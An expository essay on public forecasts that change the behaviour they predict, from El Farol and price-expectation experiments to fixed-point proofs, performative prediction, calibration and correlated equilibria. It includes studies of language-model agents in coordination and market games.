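The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this problem in 1994 with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) restate it in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*. People enjoy the bar if fewer than, say, 60 percent of them go, and would rather stay at home if it is more crowded. Each week they decide independently whether to go, knowing past attendance.

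Suppose 100 people all believe the same attendance forecast and have the same threshold for going. They all go if the forecast is 59 or lower, and none go if it is 60 or higher, so every forecast is wrong. In computer simulations of the problem, people predicted attendance using different rules, such as last week's figure or the average of the past month, and judged these rules by their results. Attendance then oscillated around 60 percent.

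A forecast can work well for a few readers and fail once many people use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, calculate the turning point for the *Minority Game*, a simplified version of El Farol in which players choose side A or B and those on the less crowded side win. Most players lean towards A, choosing it with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$. A share $f$ of the players have noticed this and choose B with probability $q$. In a large group, their advantage ends when their share reaches

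$$f^*=\frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon+2q-1}.$$

People who read a forecast that most players will choose A are in the same position. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the turning point is 25 percent. Among 100 players with 25 readers, 20 readers choose B and 5 choose A. Of the other 75 players, 30 choose B and 45 choose A, so each side has 50. With 40 readers, B has 56 players and most readers lose.

The turning point comes sooner when readers follow the forecast more reliably. If they always choose B, the turning point falls from 25 percent to 17 percent. Readers can avoid the problem by sometimes tossing a coin instead of following the forecast, but they must do so more often as their number grows. With 40 readers and $q=0.8$, they would have to toss a coin for half of their choices just to balance the two sides.

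### Markets in which people forecast the price they create

To compare the two kinds of interdependence in the laboratory, researchers need situations that differ in nothing else. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, created them with 78 participants in Amsterdam, mostly students, whom they divided into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 periods, participants predicted the next price and earned more the closer they came. The price depended on the average of their six predictions, $\bar p^e$:

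$$p=60\pm\tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar p^e-60)+\text{a small random shock}.$$

Seven markets had a plus sign, as in a stock market, where traders who expect higher prices buy more and push the price up. Six had a minus sign, as in farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and push it down. Economists call these *positive feedback* and *negative feedback*. Participants saw past prices and their own predictions, but not the formula or the others' predictions. When others predicted high, a participant earned more by predicting high under positive feedback and low under negative feedback, so predictions were complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

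Under negative feedback, the price fluctuated widely at first, but the fluctuations died out, mostly before the tenth period, and the price then stayed close to 60. Under positive feedback, it kept swinging slowly around 60 or hovered above it, but participants agreed with one another much sooner. In one positive-feedback market shown in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013), all six predictions converged on a price near 30 within two or three periods. In a negative-feedback market shown in the same work, predictions differed for about ten periods, and this disagreement helped the price to settle.

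The payment rule shows why people did not correct a shared mistake. If all six participants predict 70 and there is no random shock, the price under positive feedback is 69.5 and each earns 1,294 of a possible 1,300 points. Under negative feedback, the price is 50.5 and they earn nothing.

The difference in speed also depends on how participants form their predictions. If they predicted the last price, the gap from 60 would take about 14 periods to halve in either market. If they instead moved their predictions halfway towards the latest price each time, only 2 percent of the gap would remain after one period under negative feedback, compared with 98 percent under positive feedback. Hommes explains the results with a model in which people switch to whichever prediction rule has recently worked best. Cautious adjustment works best under negative feedback, and following the trend works best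 under positive feedback, where it also keeps the swings going.

These experiments had no public forecaster. The only information participants had in common was the history of prices, so the results show how strongly people's expectations can influence one another but do not measure trust in a published forecast.

### The same markets with language models

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, reran the experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market. Both are older models, but they reproduced the main contrast, following trends under positive feedback and mostly ignoring them under negative feedback. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 settled near 60 in 10 to 15 periods, roughly as people had, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon steadied slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 went through large, slow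 swings.

The results depended on memory. GPT-4 agents that could see only the most recent of their earlier answers did not converge in either kind of market. One GPT-3.5 upswing stopped partly by chance, when an agent lowered its prediction by 2.5 euros while writing that the price would keep rising.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in another positive-feedback market, where prices could rise far above the fundamental value of 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Groups of six people had produced bubbles in five out of six markets. Four models always produced bubbles, one did in 40 percent of runs, and ten never did. Reasoning made a difference to one of the four, Qwen3-14B, which formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning switched on and in none of 40 with it off.

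When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. Complements help explain this, because an accurate forecast has to match what the other agents are about to do to the price. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini predicted a price at or near 60 among their own copies, but each followed the trend instead when put in a separate market with five trend-following Qwen agents.

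### Do copies of one model react more alike than people?

When members of a group all received the same message but needed to make different choices, copies of one model often reacted more alike than people did. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the closest test of a public forecast in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. The trip took 60 minutes if they split equally and 100 minutes if all 50 chose the same road.

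When a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When it also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, which might become congested, the average rose to 95 minutes. The warning was a self-defeating forecast because it discouraged the switch it predicted. About 96 percent of agents used the same road round after round, although at a split of 47 to 3 any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

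Six groups of 20 people received the same warning and averaged 62 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues measured how often each participant took the recommended road and compared the people with groups of 20 copies of the model. Under the warning, 98 of 100 copies took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. The standard deviation in how often individuals took it was 3 percentage points among the copies and 27 among the people. Some people consistently followed the recommendation and others consistently avoided it, which plausibly kept the group near an even split, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

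The size of the effect depends on the model. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning also made agents avoid the recommended road, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to the average trip. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini no longer locked onto one road, but the warning still lengthened trips. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

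*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that identical reasoning tends to help two copies of a model when they gain by matching each other and to hurt them when they need to differ. Chong and colleagues cite a study of 16 models in which copies still matched 27 percent of the time when they would have gained by differing, compared with 4 percent for people. Their own pilot had only 11 players and one to three runs per setting. In the pilot, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro made correlated choices, while copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost uncorrelated. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents they played with.

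The evidence from markets is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the prediction rules of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents varied less than people's, but Saxena and colleagues found that copies of the bubble-forming models disagreed with one another roughly as much as people did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information.

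Copies of a model can also come to behave differently as their experiences diverge. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents all chose the same road on the first day. After six days of adjustment, 15 used one road and 25 the other, and both roads took 65 minutes. Takata and colleagues placed 20 copies of GPT-4o around a simulated El Farol bar. The copies could talk to their neighbours and keep their own memories. Attendance settled slightly above the 60 percent limit, and in one run some agents stayed outside to the end.

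More information about others does not reliably help copies of a model spread out. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small model observe one another's past actions in six games. The agents imitated those they observed in five games and avoided their choices in an El Farol game. When agents gained by agreeing, observing more of the others tended to raise the group's welfare or leave it unchanged. It tended to lower welfare in the El Farol game, where many agents could react to the same crowd at once.

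People who share roads with agents can take advantage of the agents' tendency to choose the same road. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups of 5 people and 15 agents, all of whom received the warning. The people took the road that the agents avoided in 91 percent of rounds. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

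## Whether a public forecast of group behaviour can be correct

The warning in the road experiment was wrong because the agents reacted to it. A forecaster who knew how they would react could have published a different figure, but the agents would have reacted to that too. For almost a century, economists and philosophers have argued about whether adjusting the forecast in this way can produce a *correct public forecast*, one that matches the outcome after people have reacted to it.

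### Holmes, Moriarty and the endless correction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that a public forecast of group behaviour could not be correct. He wrote a book on the subject during a stay at Harvard, and it appeared in Austria in 1928, according to *Fortune Tellers*, a history of American economic forecasting (Friedman, 2014). Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for the regular patterns that Harvard's forecasters were looking for. He also argued that even if they found such patterns, any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

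Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way, and Moriarty can wait at either. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he gets off early. But Moriarty may foresee this and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should ride to Dover. Morgenstern saw no end to this chain of guesses, and thought that more people would make it worse.

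The argument has four steps:

1. If people believe a public forecast, some of them change what they do.
2. Their changed behaviour makes the forecast wrong.
3. The forecaster can publish a corrected figure, but people will react to that as well and make it wrong too.
4. Therefore no widely believed forecast can be correct.

The third step is the weak one because, although people may well react to a corrected figure, their reaction could bring the outcome to exactly that figure. This happens in a bank run, where depositors make the forecast true by reacting to it. It is less obvious that this can happen when people react against a forecast.

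### A figure that includes its own effect

Two papers published in 1954 showed that it can. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, while Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity. Both papers treat the outcome as a function $R(P)$ of the published forecast $P$. A correct public forecast is a solution of

$$R(P)=P.$$

Suppose a candidate would win 48 percent of the vote if voters expected a tie. Some voters like to back the winner, so each point by which the forecast falls below 50 percent costs the candidate another 0.3 points:

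$$R(P)=0.48+0.3\,(P-0.5).$$

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 48 percent, the candidate wins 47.4 percent. The correct forecast is the solution of $R(P)=P$, which is $0.33/0.7$, or about 47.1 percent. Voters still react to that forecast, but their reaction produces the published result. Political scientists call the pull towards the leader a *bandwagon effect*. If voters instead move towards the candidate who is behind, out of sympathy, they show an *underdog effect*, and the 0.3 has a minus sign. The correct forecast is then $0.63/1.3$, or about 48.5 percent.

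| Published forecast | Result with bandwagon effect | Result with underdog effect |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| 47.1% | **47.1%** | 48.9% |
| 48% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| 48.5% | 47.6% | **48.5%** |
| 60% | 51% | 45% |

The candidate loses under either correct forecast. But with a bandwagon effect, a pollster who falsely published a forecast of 60 percent would make the candidate win.

The general proof works even if $R$ is not a straight line, as long as $R$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 100 percent. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100 percent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the difference between outcome and forecast, $R(P)-P$, starts at or above zero and ends at or below it. Because this difference is continuous, it must equal zero for at least one forecast, and that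 forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself.

In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, suppliers base their plans on the price they expect, and their expectation depends on the forecast. According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, one that the forecaster keeps secret. A forecaster who can work out what would happen under any given expectation can also find a figure that will be correct even after it is published.

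The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that a forecaster eventually reaches a correct forecast through repeated corrections. This would work in the bandwagon example, where the forecasts 48, 47.4 and 47.22 approach 47.14. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood the theorem. With a stronger underdog effect, a correct forecast can exist even though repeated corrections move away from it. Suppose the candidate gains 1.5 points for each point the forecast is below 50 percent and loses 1.5 for each point above. A forecast of 48 percent then produces 51, a forecast of 51 produces 46.5, and a forecast of 46.5 produces 53.25, so each correction misses by more than the last. Yet a forecast of 49.2 percent is correct, and a pollster who knows how voters react can calculate it before publishing.

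### Reactions that jump

The proof requires the result to vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose a ballot measure wins 60 percent of the vote if the published forecast is 50 percent or less, but only 40 percent if the forecast is higher, because supporters then assume it will pass and stay home. No forecast can be correct, because the result is always 60 or 40 percent, and a forecast of 60 produces 40 while a forecast of 40 produces 60.

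A government's response can have the same effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policy makers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the cases and without it they always occur, so the forecast is wrong whether it is high or low.

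Boeken and colleagues suggest publishing a *conditional forecast* instead, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it". Both statements are true whatever policy makers decide after reading them. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and if no hidden cause influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables influence which, these conditions are necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. Climate scientists already publish conditional forecasts when they predict temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

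Conditional forecasts are less useful when the forecaster wants to predict the group's own behaviour. A navigation company could publish the travel time for every possible division of traffic between two roads, and the table would stay correct however drivers reacted to it. But drivers could not learn from it which division to expect. To keep a forecast of drivers' choices correct however they reacted, the company would have to make it conditional on those same choices, and it would then contain no information about what they will choose.

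A group can react gradually to a forecast even though its members do not. Every forecast for the hundred bar-goers was wrong because they all had the same threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a forecast of 50 would bring 50 people. Whether a correct forecast exists can therefore depend on how much people's thresholds differ.

A related objection is that people and votes come in whole numbers. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, argued that Simon's proof was invalid because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. This is a serious problem for forecasting a single contrarian, who votes if the forecast says they won't and stays at home if it says they will, but it matters much less in a large electorate. Suppose that adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than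 one vote. Somewhere between zero and the whole electorate, there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower is not too high and the higher is not too low. The error changes by at most two votes between them, so at least one of them is within one vote of the result it produces. In the ballot-measure example with 1,000 voters, the best possible forecast misses by 100 votes because the result jumps by far more than one vote between two neighbouring forecasts.

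*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the broader criticism that Simon's proof rests more on an assumption about society than on mathematics. This is right in that no theorem can establish that voters react continuously. But Morgenstern had claimed that every widely accepted forecast must fail, which one possible counterexample is enough to refute. An ordinary election forecast that voters believed and that came true would also refute it.

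### What the forecaster has to know

A pollster also has to find the correct figure, which depends on how much people trust the forecast. Suppose that voters who distrust forecasts expect a tie. In the bandwagon example, the correct forecast is 47.1 percent if trust is full. If trust is one half, the forecast has half the effect, and the correct figure is 47.6 percent. A pollster who wrongly assumed full trust would miss the result by only 0.4 points.

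When voters react strongly to a forecast, the same mistake produces a much larger error. If the bandwagon effect is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the correct forecast is 30 percent at full trust and 46.4 percent at half trust. If a pollster published 30 percent and voters only half trusted it, the result would be 39 percent.

Palacio-Vera doubts that forecasters could ever learn enough to use the 1954 result, even where a correct forecast exists. Groups with many hermits are an exception. Palacio-Vera also describes how Rothschild in 1964 extended the result to farm markets, where today's expected price determines tomorrow's supply. A stable market approaches equilibrium in shrinking swings if public forecasts are perfect, but never reaches it if they are imperfect.

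Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied forecasts in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A *statistically correct* forecast must match the distribution of prices, not a single price. Jordan found that such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

A fish market shows one way in which this can happen. In festival weeks, local buyers want more fish, which raises the price from 10 to 11. In other weeks they want less, and the price falls to 9. Visitors don't know the festival calendar. If they did, they would buy less in festival weeks and more in other weeks, and the price would always be 10. A forecaster who knows the calendar now publishes a price forecast each week:

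- If the forecasts for the two kinds of week differ, visitors can tell which kind it is. The price is then 10 in both, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong.
- If the forecasts are the same, visitors learn nothing. The price is 11 in some weeks and 9 in others, so the forecast is wrong again.

Even the smallest difference between the forecasts for the two kinds of week reveals which kind it is, so the reaction changes abruptly. By ignoring the calendar, a forecaster could correctly announce that prices of 9 and 11 were equally likely, if the two kinds of week were equally common.

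A correct forecast can also be hard to compute. The computation is easy when the forecast is a single number and the group's reaction to it is known and continuous. The forecaster checks whether a forecast of 50 percent would be too low or too high, discards the lower or upper half of the range accordingly, and repeats the check at the midpoint of what remains. Twenty rounds locate a correct forecast to within a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

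A correct forecast can be much harder to find when it covers hundreds of roads at once. Under squared error, a stable predictor matches the average outcome it produces, unless a limit on the allowed forecasts prevents this. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once reactions are even slightly too strong to guarantee that retraining converges, finding a stable predictor can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no fast method. This is true even if outcomes respond linearly to the forecasts. Without limits on the forecasts, the linear case would only require solving a set of linear equations, but forecasts of shares have to stay between 0 and 100 percent. The paper also shows that any method that learns only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

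Finally, a forecaster who has found the correct figure may do better by publishing a different one. The lender in the loan example had a lower expected loss at a score of 0.85 than at the correct score of 0.70. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules do not always reward correct forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes. One of their remedies is to score a forecast by an estimate of the gap between it and the outcomes it produces. For example, a lender could multiply the errors for two applicants with the same score. On average, the product equals the squared gap between the score and the repayment rate, which is zero at a score of 0.70 and about 0.011 at 0.85.

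### Forecasts that are correct on average

Perdomo took up Morgenstern's question again in 2025 and did without continuity altogether. The price is a weaker idea of correctness. The forecaster may choose at random between several figures, and must pass a set of tests instead of getting every forecast right. Each test $c$ gives a weight to every occasion, depending on the features $x$ of the case and the forecast $p$, and the weighted average error must be close to zero:

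$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

If every occasion has the same weight, this means that the average forecast matches the average outcome $y$. A test that gives more weight to higher forecasts can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates them.

The proof turns a problem about society into a game against an opponent:

1. **The game.** In each round the forecaster announces a forecasting rule. The opponent sees the forecast that the rule gives and then picks any outcome between 0 and 1.
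2. **Online calibration.** The forecaster uses an algorithm that keeps past errors in balance. For each figure it might announce, the algorithm adds up past errors, with weights that can favour those made at similar figures. It then announces a figure for which this sum is zero. If there is none, it announces 1 when outcomes have tended to exceed forecasts and 0 when they have tended to fall short. Either way, the next error cannot push the balance further in the direction it already leans, so average errors shrink whatever the opponent does.
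3. **The population.** Real people now take the opponent's place. However abruptly they react, they cannot do worse than an opponent who was free to choose any outcome. This is why the proof needs no smoothness.
4. **Conversion to a randomized predictor.** After $n$ rounds, the forecaster keeps all $n$ rules and picks one at random for each new case. The average errors on new cases will probably be close to those in the game.

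In the ballot-measure example, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to forecast 50 percent or 50.1 percent. The measure would win 60 percent of the vote half of the time and 40 percent the other half. The average forecast of 50.05 percent would nearly match the average result of 50 percent, even though every forecast would miss by about ten points.

Anyone who checked only the occasions when the forecast was exactly 50 percent would find a result of 60 percent every time. The algorithm's guarantee does not cover this check, because it applies only to tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast, and these can hardly distinguish 50 from 50.1. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) allows for tests with jumps by drawing each forecast at random, but its guarantee assumes that the outcome does not depend on which figure is drawn, whereas readers of a public forecast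 see the figure and react to it. Perdomo's theorem therefore does not overturn the conclusion that some groups have no correct single forecast.

A forecast can also pass the tests without being informative. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it passes every continuous test. But the event happens half of the time while the forecast barely moves, so the forecast explains none of the variance in outcomes, and its squared error equals that variance, 0.25. If the forecaster had announced 0 percent, the event would have had a probability of 1 percent and the squared error would have been 0.01.

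### From one total to many forecasts

In Perdomo's model, an outcome depends only on its own case and forecast. The model still covers a public forecast of a single group total if the case is the whole group on one day, the forecast is the published share, and the outcome is the resulting share. The members can affect one another to any degree, because the total's response to the forecast includes all their reactions.

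But each day now counts as only one round. With ten tests and 95 percent confidence, Perdomo's bound guarantees an average error below about 12 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and about 1.2 points after a million. A hospital system might see a million patients, but 10,000 daily traffic forecasts would take 27 years, and drivers would have to react the same way throughout. The bound is of no practical use for national elections. It is a worst case, though, and real errors may shrink faster.

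The theorem does not cover separate forecasts about people who react to one another. The model leaves out the fact that Ana's choice of road depends on the forecast about Ben, so the conversion step can fail. Suppose the forecaster has saved two rules, one forecasting that Ana will take the main road and Ben the side road, and the other forecasting the reverse. If both drivers believe the app, each rule is correct every time.

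Now the forecaster picks a rule at random for each person, as the conversion step requires. Half of the time, Ana and Ben get forecasts from different rules. If the app shows both on the main road, both take the side road to avoid each other, and both forecasts are wrong. If it shows both on the side road, both take the main road. A forecast that Ana will take the main road now comes true only half of the time, although it was always right during training. The forecaster could avoid this by picking one rule for everybody each day. That would mean treating all of a day's forecasts as a single case with many outcomes, which goes beyond what Perdomo proved.

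Others had shown that correct forecasts of this kind can exist. Geiger and colleagues use a small-scale model in which an assistant forecasts what every user will do. They prove that every *strict* equilibrium, in which each person would lose by switching, corresponds to a correct forecast. Ana and Ben's game has two strict equilibria. Holmes and Moriarty's game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice, because whichever player is worse off would switch.

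A newspaper does better to forecast that each man is equally likely to choose either station. This would leave both men indifferent, so neither would have a reason to contradict the forecast, but neither would have a reason to choose by tossing a coin. Geiger and colleagues cite a result by the game theorist John Harsanyi that solves this problem. If small random variations affect the players' payoffs, a strict equilibrium almost certainly exists. Holmes may slightly prefer Dover on some days and the earlier station on others, and Moriarty's preference may vary too. If these preferences are private and equally likely to favour either station, each man follows his own, and readers see even odds. Morgenstern's own example then has a correct public forecast, as long as the forecast gives probabilities.

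### Roads, cafeterias and other shared facilities

An assistant for a large facility usually cannot observe every user, and forecasting each person's lunch hour would be intrusive. Geiger and colleagues therefore also asked whether a correct forecast of *total* use exists. In their large-scale model, no individual noticeably affects the total, and payoffs depend on how many people use each time slot, not on who they are. Users must also differ in their preferences, so the model does not cover the hundred identical bar-goers.

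Under these conditions, Geiger and colleagues prove that a correct forecast exists for any number of slots. The forecast is a probability distribution because the mix of users can change from day to day in ways the assistant cannot observe. Like Simon's proof, theirs uses a fixed-point theorem, but it applies the theorem to the set of all such distributions instead of a range of numbers. It also follows that users who respond to a correct forecast are in equilibrium, so none of them would gain by ignoring it.

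Suppose people can eat at noon or at one o'clock. Each person has a preference for noon between 0 and 1, and goes at noon if it exceeds $m$, the average share of people forecast to do so. On half of all days, preferences are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, and the share who go at noon is $1.5-2m$. On the other days, preferences are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.85, and the share is $1.7-2m$. The average share is then $1.6-2m$. If the forecast is correct, this average equals $m$, so $m$ is 53.3 percent. The correct forecast is that either 43.3 or 63.3 percent will go at noon, with equal probability.

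The assistant has to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. If it publishes yesterday's attendance as today's forecast, its errors can grow. Take a cafeteria where every day is of the first kind, so that the correct forecast is 50 percent. If the assistant forecasts that 60 percent of people will come at noon, only 30 percent come. The next day it forecasts 30 percent and 90 percent come, and the day after that it forecasts 90 percent and nobody comes. From then on, the cafeteria is full at noon one day and empty the next.

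In Expodamp, a method from Geiger and colleagues, the assistant corrects only a fraction of yesterday's error, just as the trackers and hermits corrected their expectations. If raising the forecast by one point changes the outcome by $\beta$ points, the best fraction is $1/(1-\beta)$. Here $\beta$ is $-2$, so the best fraction is a third. After a forecast of 60 and an outcome of 30, the assistant would publish 50, and the outcome would also be 50.

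Geiger and colleagues tried Expodamp in a campus cafeteria with around 400 users a day. A web app published a forecast of the queue each morning, using Expodamp for 35 days and the average of all earlier days for another 35. The mean squared error was 69.6 with Expodamp and 74.3 with the average, a difference of about 6 percent. This is weak evidence that Expodamp accounted better for people's reactions. Only 15 to 45 people used the app each day, so the forecast can have changed the queue only a little. The two methods also ran at different times, and the queue may have been easier to predict during one of the periods.

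## When several forecasts would each come true

In the cafeteria where everyone adjusts to the forecast queue, 50 percent is the only forecast that can come true. Ana and Ben's game has two such forecasts: Ana takes the main road and Ben takes the other, or the reverse. The app is equally accurate either way, but whoever takes the main road saves five minutes.

### Correct forecasts and equilibria

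Suppose a public forecast names one action for each person, everyone fully believes it, and nobody is ever indifferent between two actions. The forecast then comes true exactly when it names a strict Nash equilibrium. To see why, write $a_i$ for the action forecast for person $i$ and $a_{-i}$ for the actions forecast for the others. Each person takes the best response to $a_{-i}$, so the forecast comes true if

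$$\text{BestResponse}_i(a_{-i})=a_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

This is also the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is strict because nobody is indifferent, so anyone who switched alone would be worse off. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* states the result in this form. A similar result by Geiger and colleagues also covers forecasts that give probabilities, if people know only what is public about one another. That condition would fail if Ana had seen Ben turn into the side road, because she would then not need the app.

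For example, ten neighbours each decide whether to join a bulk order. Joining always costs 1, and it brings a benefit of 3 only if at least six others join. Staying out has no cost or benefit. The table shows what happens when a forecast names who will join and all ten believe it.

| Number forecast to join | Number who join |
|---|---|
| 0 | **0** |
| 1 to 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 to 9 | 10 |
| 10 | **10** |

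The forecast of six is wrong about all ten neighbours. The six people it names stay out because each sees only five others on the list, and the remaining four join because each sees six.

As in the project game, only "none join" and "all join" are correct, and they can't be ranked by accuracy, although welfare is 0 in one case and 20 in the other. Repeated retraining leads to ten from any first forecast of seven or more and to zero from any lower one, so the outcome still depends on the forecaster's first guess.

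The condition that nobody is indifferent also matters. Suppose the forecast gives each neighbour an independent probability of about 54 percent of joining. A neighbour who believes this sees a one-in-three chance that at least six others will join, so the expected benefit of joining is 1, the same as the cost. This is an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because the neighbours are indifferent, like Holmes and Moriarty at even odds. If they all happen to join, the forecast is wrong.

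The optimistic forecast can come true even if the neighbours don't fully believe it. Suppose that each neighbour would otherwise expect nobody else to join, and places trust $\tau$ in the forecast that all will join. The expected benefit of joining is then $3\tau$ and the cost is 1, so the forecast comes true if $\tau$ is above one third. If joining cost 2.4, $\tau$ would have to be above 0.8. The forecast that nobody will join would come true at any level of trust, because it matches what the neighbours already expect.

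### Coins and umpires

A newspaper could choose between the two correct forecasts by tossing a coin each month. If the coin lands heads, it forecasts that all ten neighbours will join the bulk order, and if tails, that none will. If the neighbours believe the newspaper, it is right every month, although the coin has nothing to do with the order. Economists call such an announcement a *sunspot*, a public signal that carries no information about the world but can still affect behaviour because people expect others to act on it. The name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who blamed business cycles on the sunspot cycle's effect on harvests.

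People could also all read the announcement the opposite way and do the reverse of what it predicts. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* that this is an equilibrium too. The newspaper would be wrong every month, but no neighbour would gain by being the only one to change their habit.

Sunspots are a special case of *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) describes it with an umpire who tells the players in advance how likely each combination of actions is. The umpire then draws one combination with those probabilities and tells each player only their own recommended action. This is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendations while the others follow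 theirs.

Private recommendations can achieve outcomes that a public forecast cannot. Suppose two fishing crews share a bay, and each chooses a small or a large catch. If both choose a large one, the stock collapses. The table gives their earnings, with the first crew's listed first.

| | Second crew: small | Second crew: large |
|---|---|---|
| **First crew: small** | 25, 25 | 10, 30 |
| **First crew: large** | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

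A forecast that both crews will take a small catch would prove wrong, because each crew would respond by taking a large one. The correct forecasts are that one crew will take a large catch and the other a small one, or that each will take a large catch with a probability of one third. The two crews earn a total of 40 under each of these correct forecasts.

Suppose an umpire draws one of three cards at random: both small, first crew large, or second crew large. The umpire then tells each crew only its own recommendation. A crew told "small" knows that the other is equally likely to have been told "small" or "large". It expects 17.5 from a small catch and 15 from a large one, so it obeys. A crew told "large" knows that the other was told "small", so it also obeys, earning 30 rather than 25. Together the crews now average 43.3. But if the umpire read out both recommendations, each crew would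 switch to a large catch whenever both were told "small".

### What calibrated forecasts lead to

Foster and Vohra proved that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without an umpire. In their model, two players meet repeatedly. Each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to them. Over time, the frequencies of the combinations of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

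Ana and Ben's game shows the idea of the proof. On the evenings when Ana chose the main road, she forecast at most an 80 percent chance of finding Ben there, because otherwise the side road would have been her best response. Since her forecasts were calibrated, Ben was on the main road on at most 80 percent of those evenings in the long run, so Ana would not have gained by switching to the side road on all of them. The same argument applies to her evenings on the side road and to Ben's choices, so neither player would have gained from such a switch, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires. The players' actions can be correlated because both react to the same history.

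The result requires an indifferent player to always break ties the same way. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose both players always forecast a 50% chance of heads, but show heads in even-numbered rounds and tails in odd-numbered rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time, and the player who wants them to differ could win every round by showing the opposite side.

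Calibration does little to narrow down what will happen. Foster and Vohra also proved that in almost every game, players with suitable calibrated forecasts can reach any correlated equilibrium. So the fishing crews might end up with the umpire's average of 43.3, or with one crew taking a large catch every season.

Foster and Vohra's players must choose each forecast partly at random and keep it secret to stay calibrated whatever the other player does, but a public forecaster cannot keep its forecast secret. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, avoid this problem by using only continuous tests of calibration, as Perdomo did. Their forecasting rule uses no randomness and passes all such tests, even if people know the forecast in advance.

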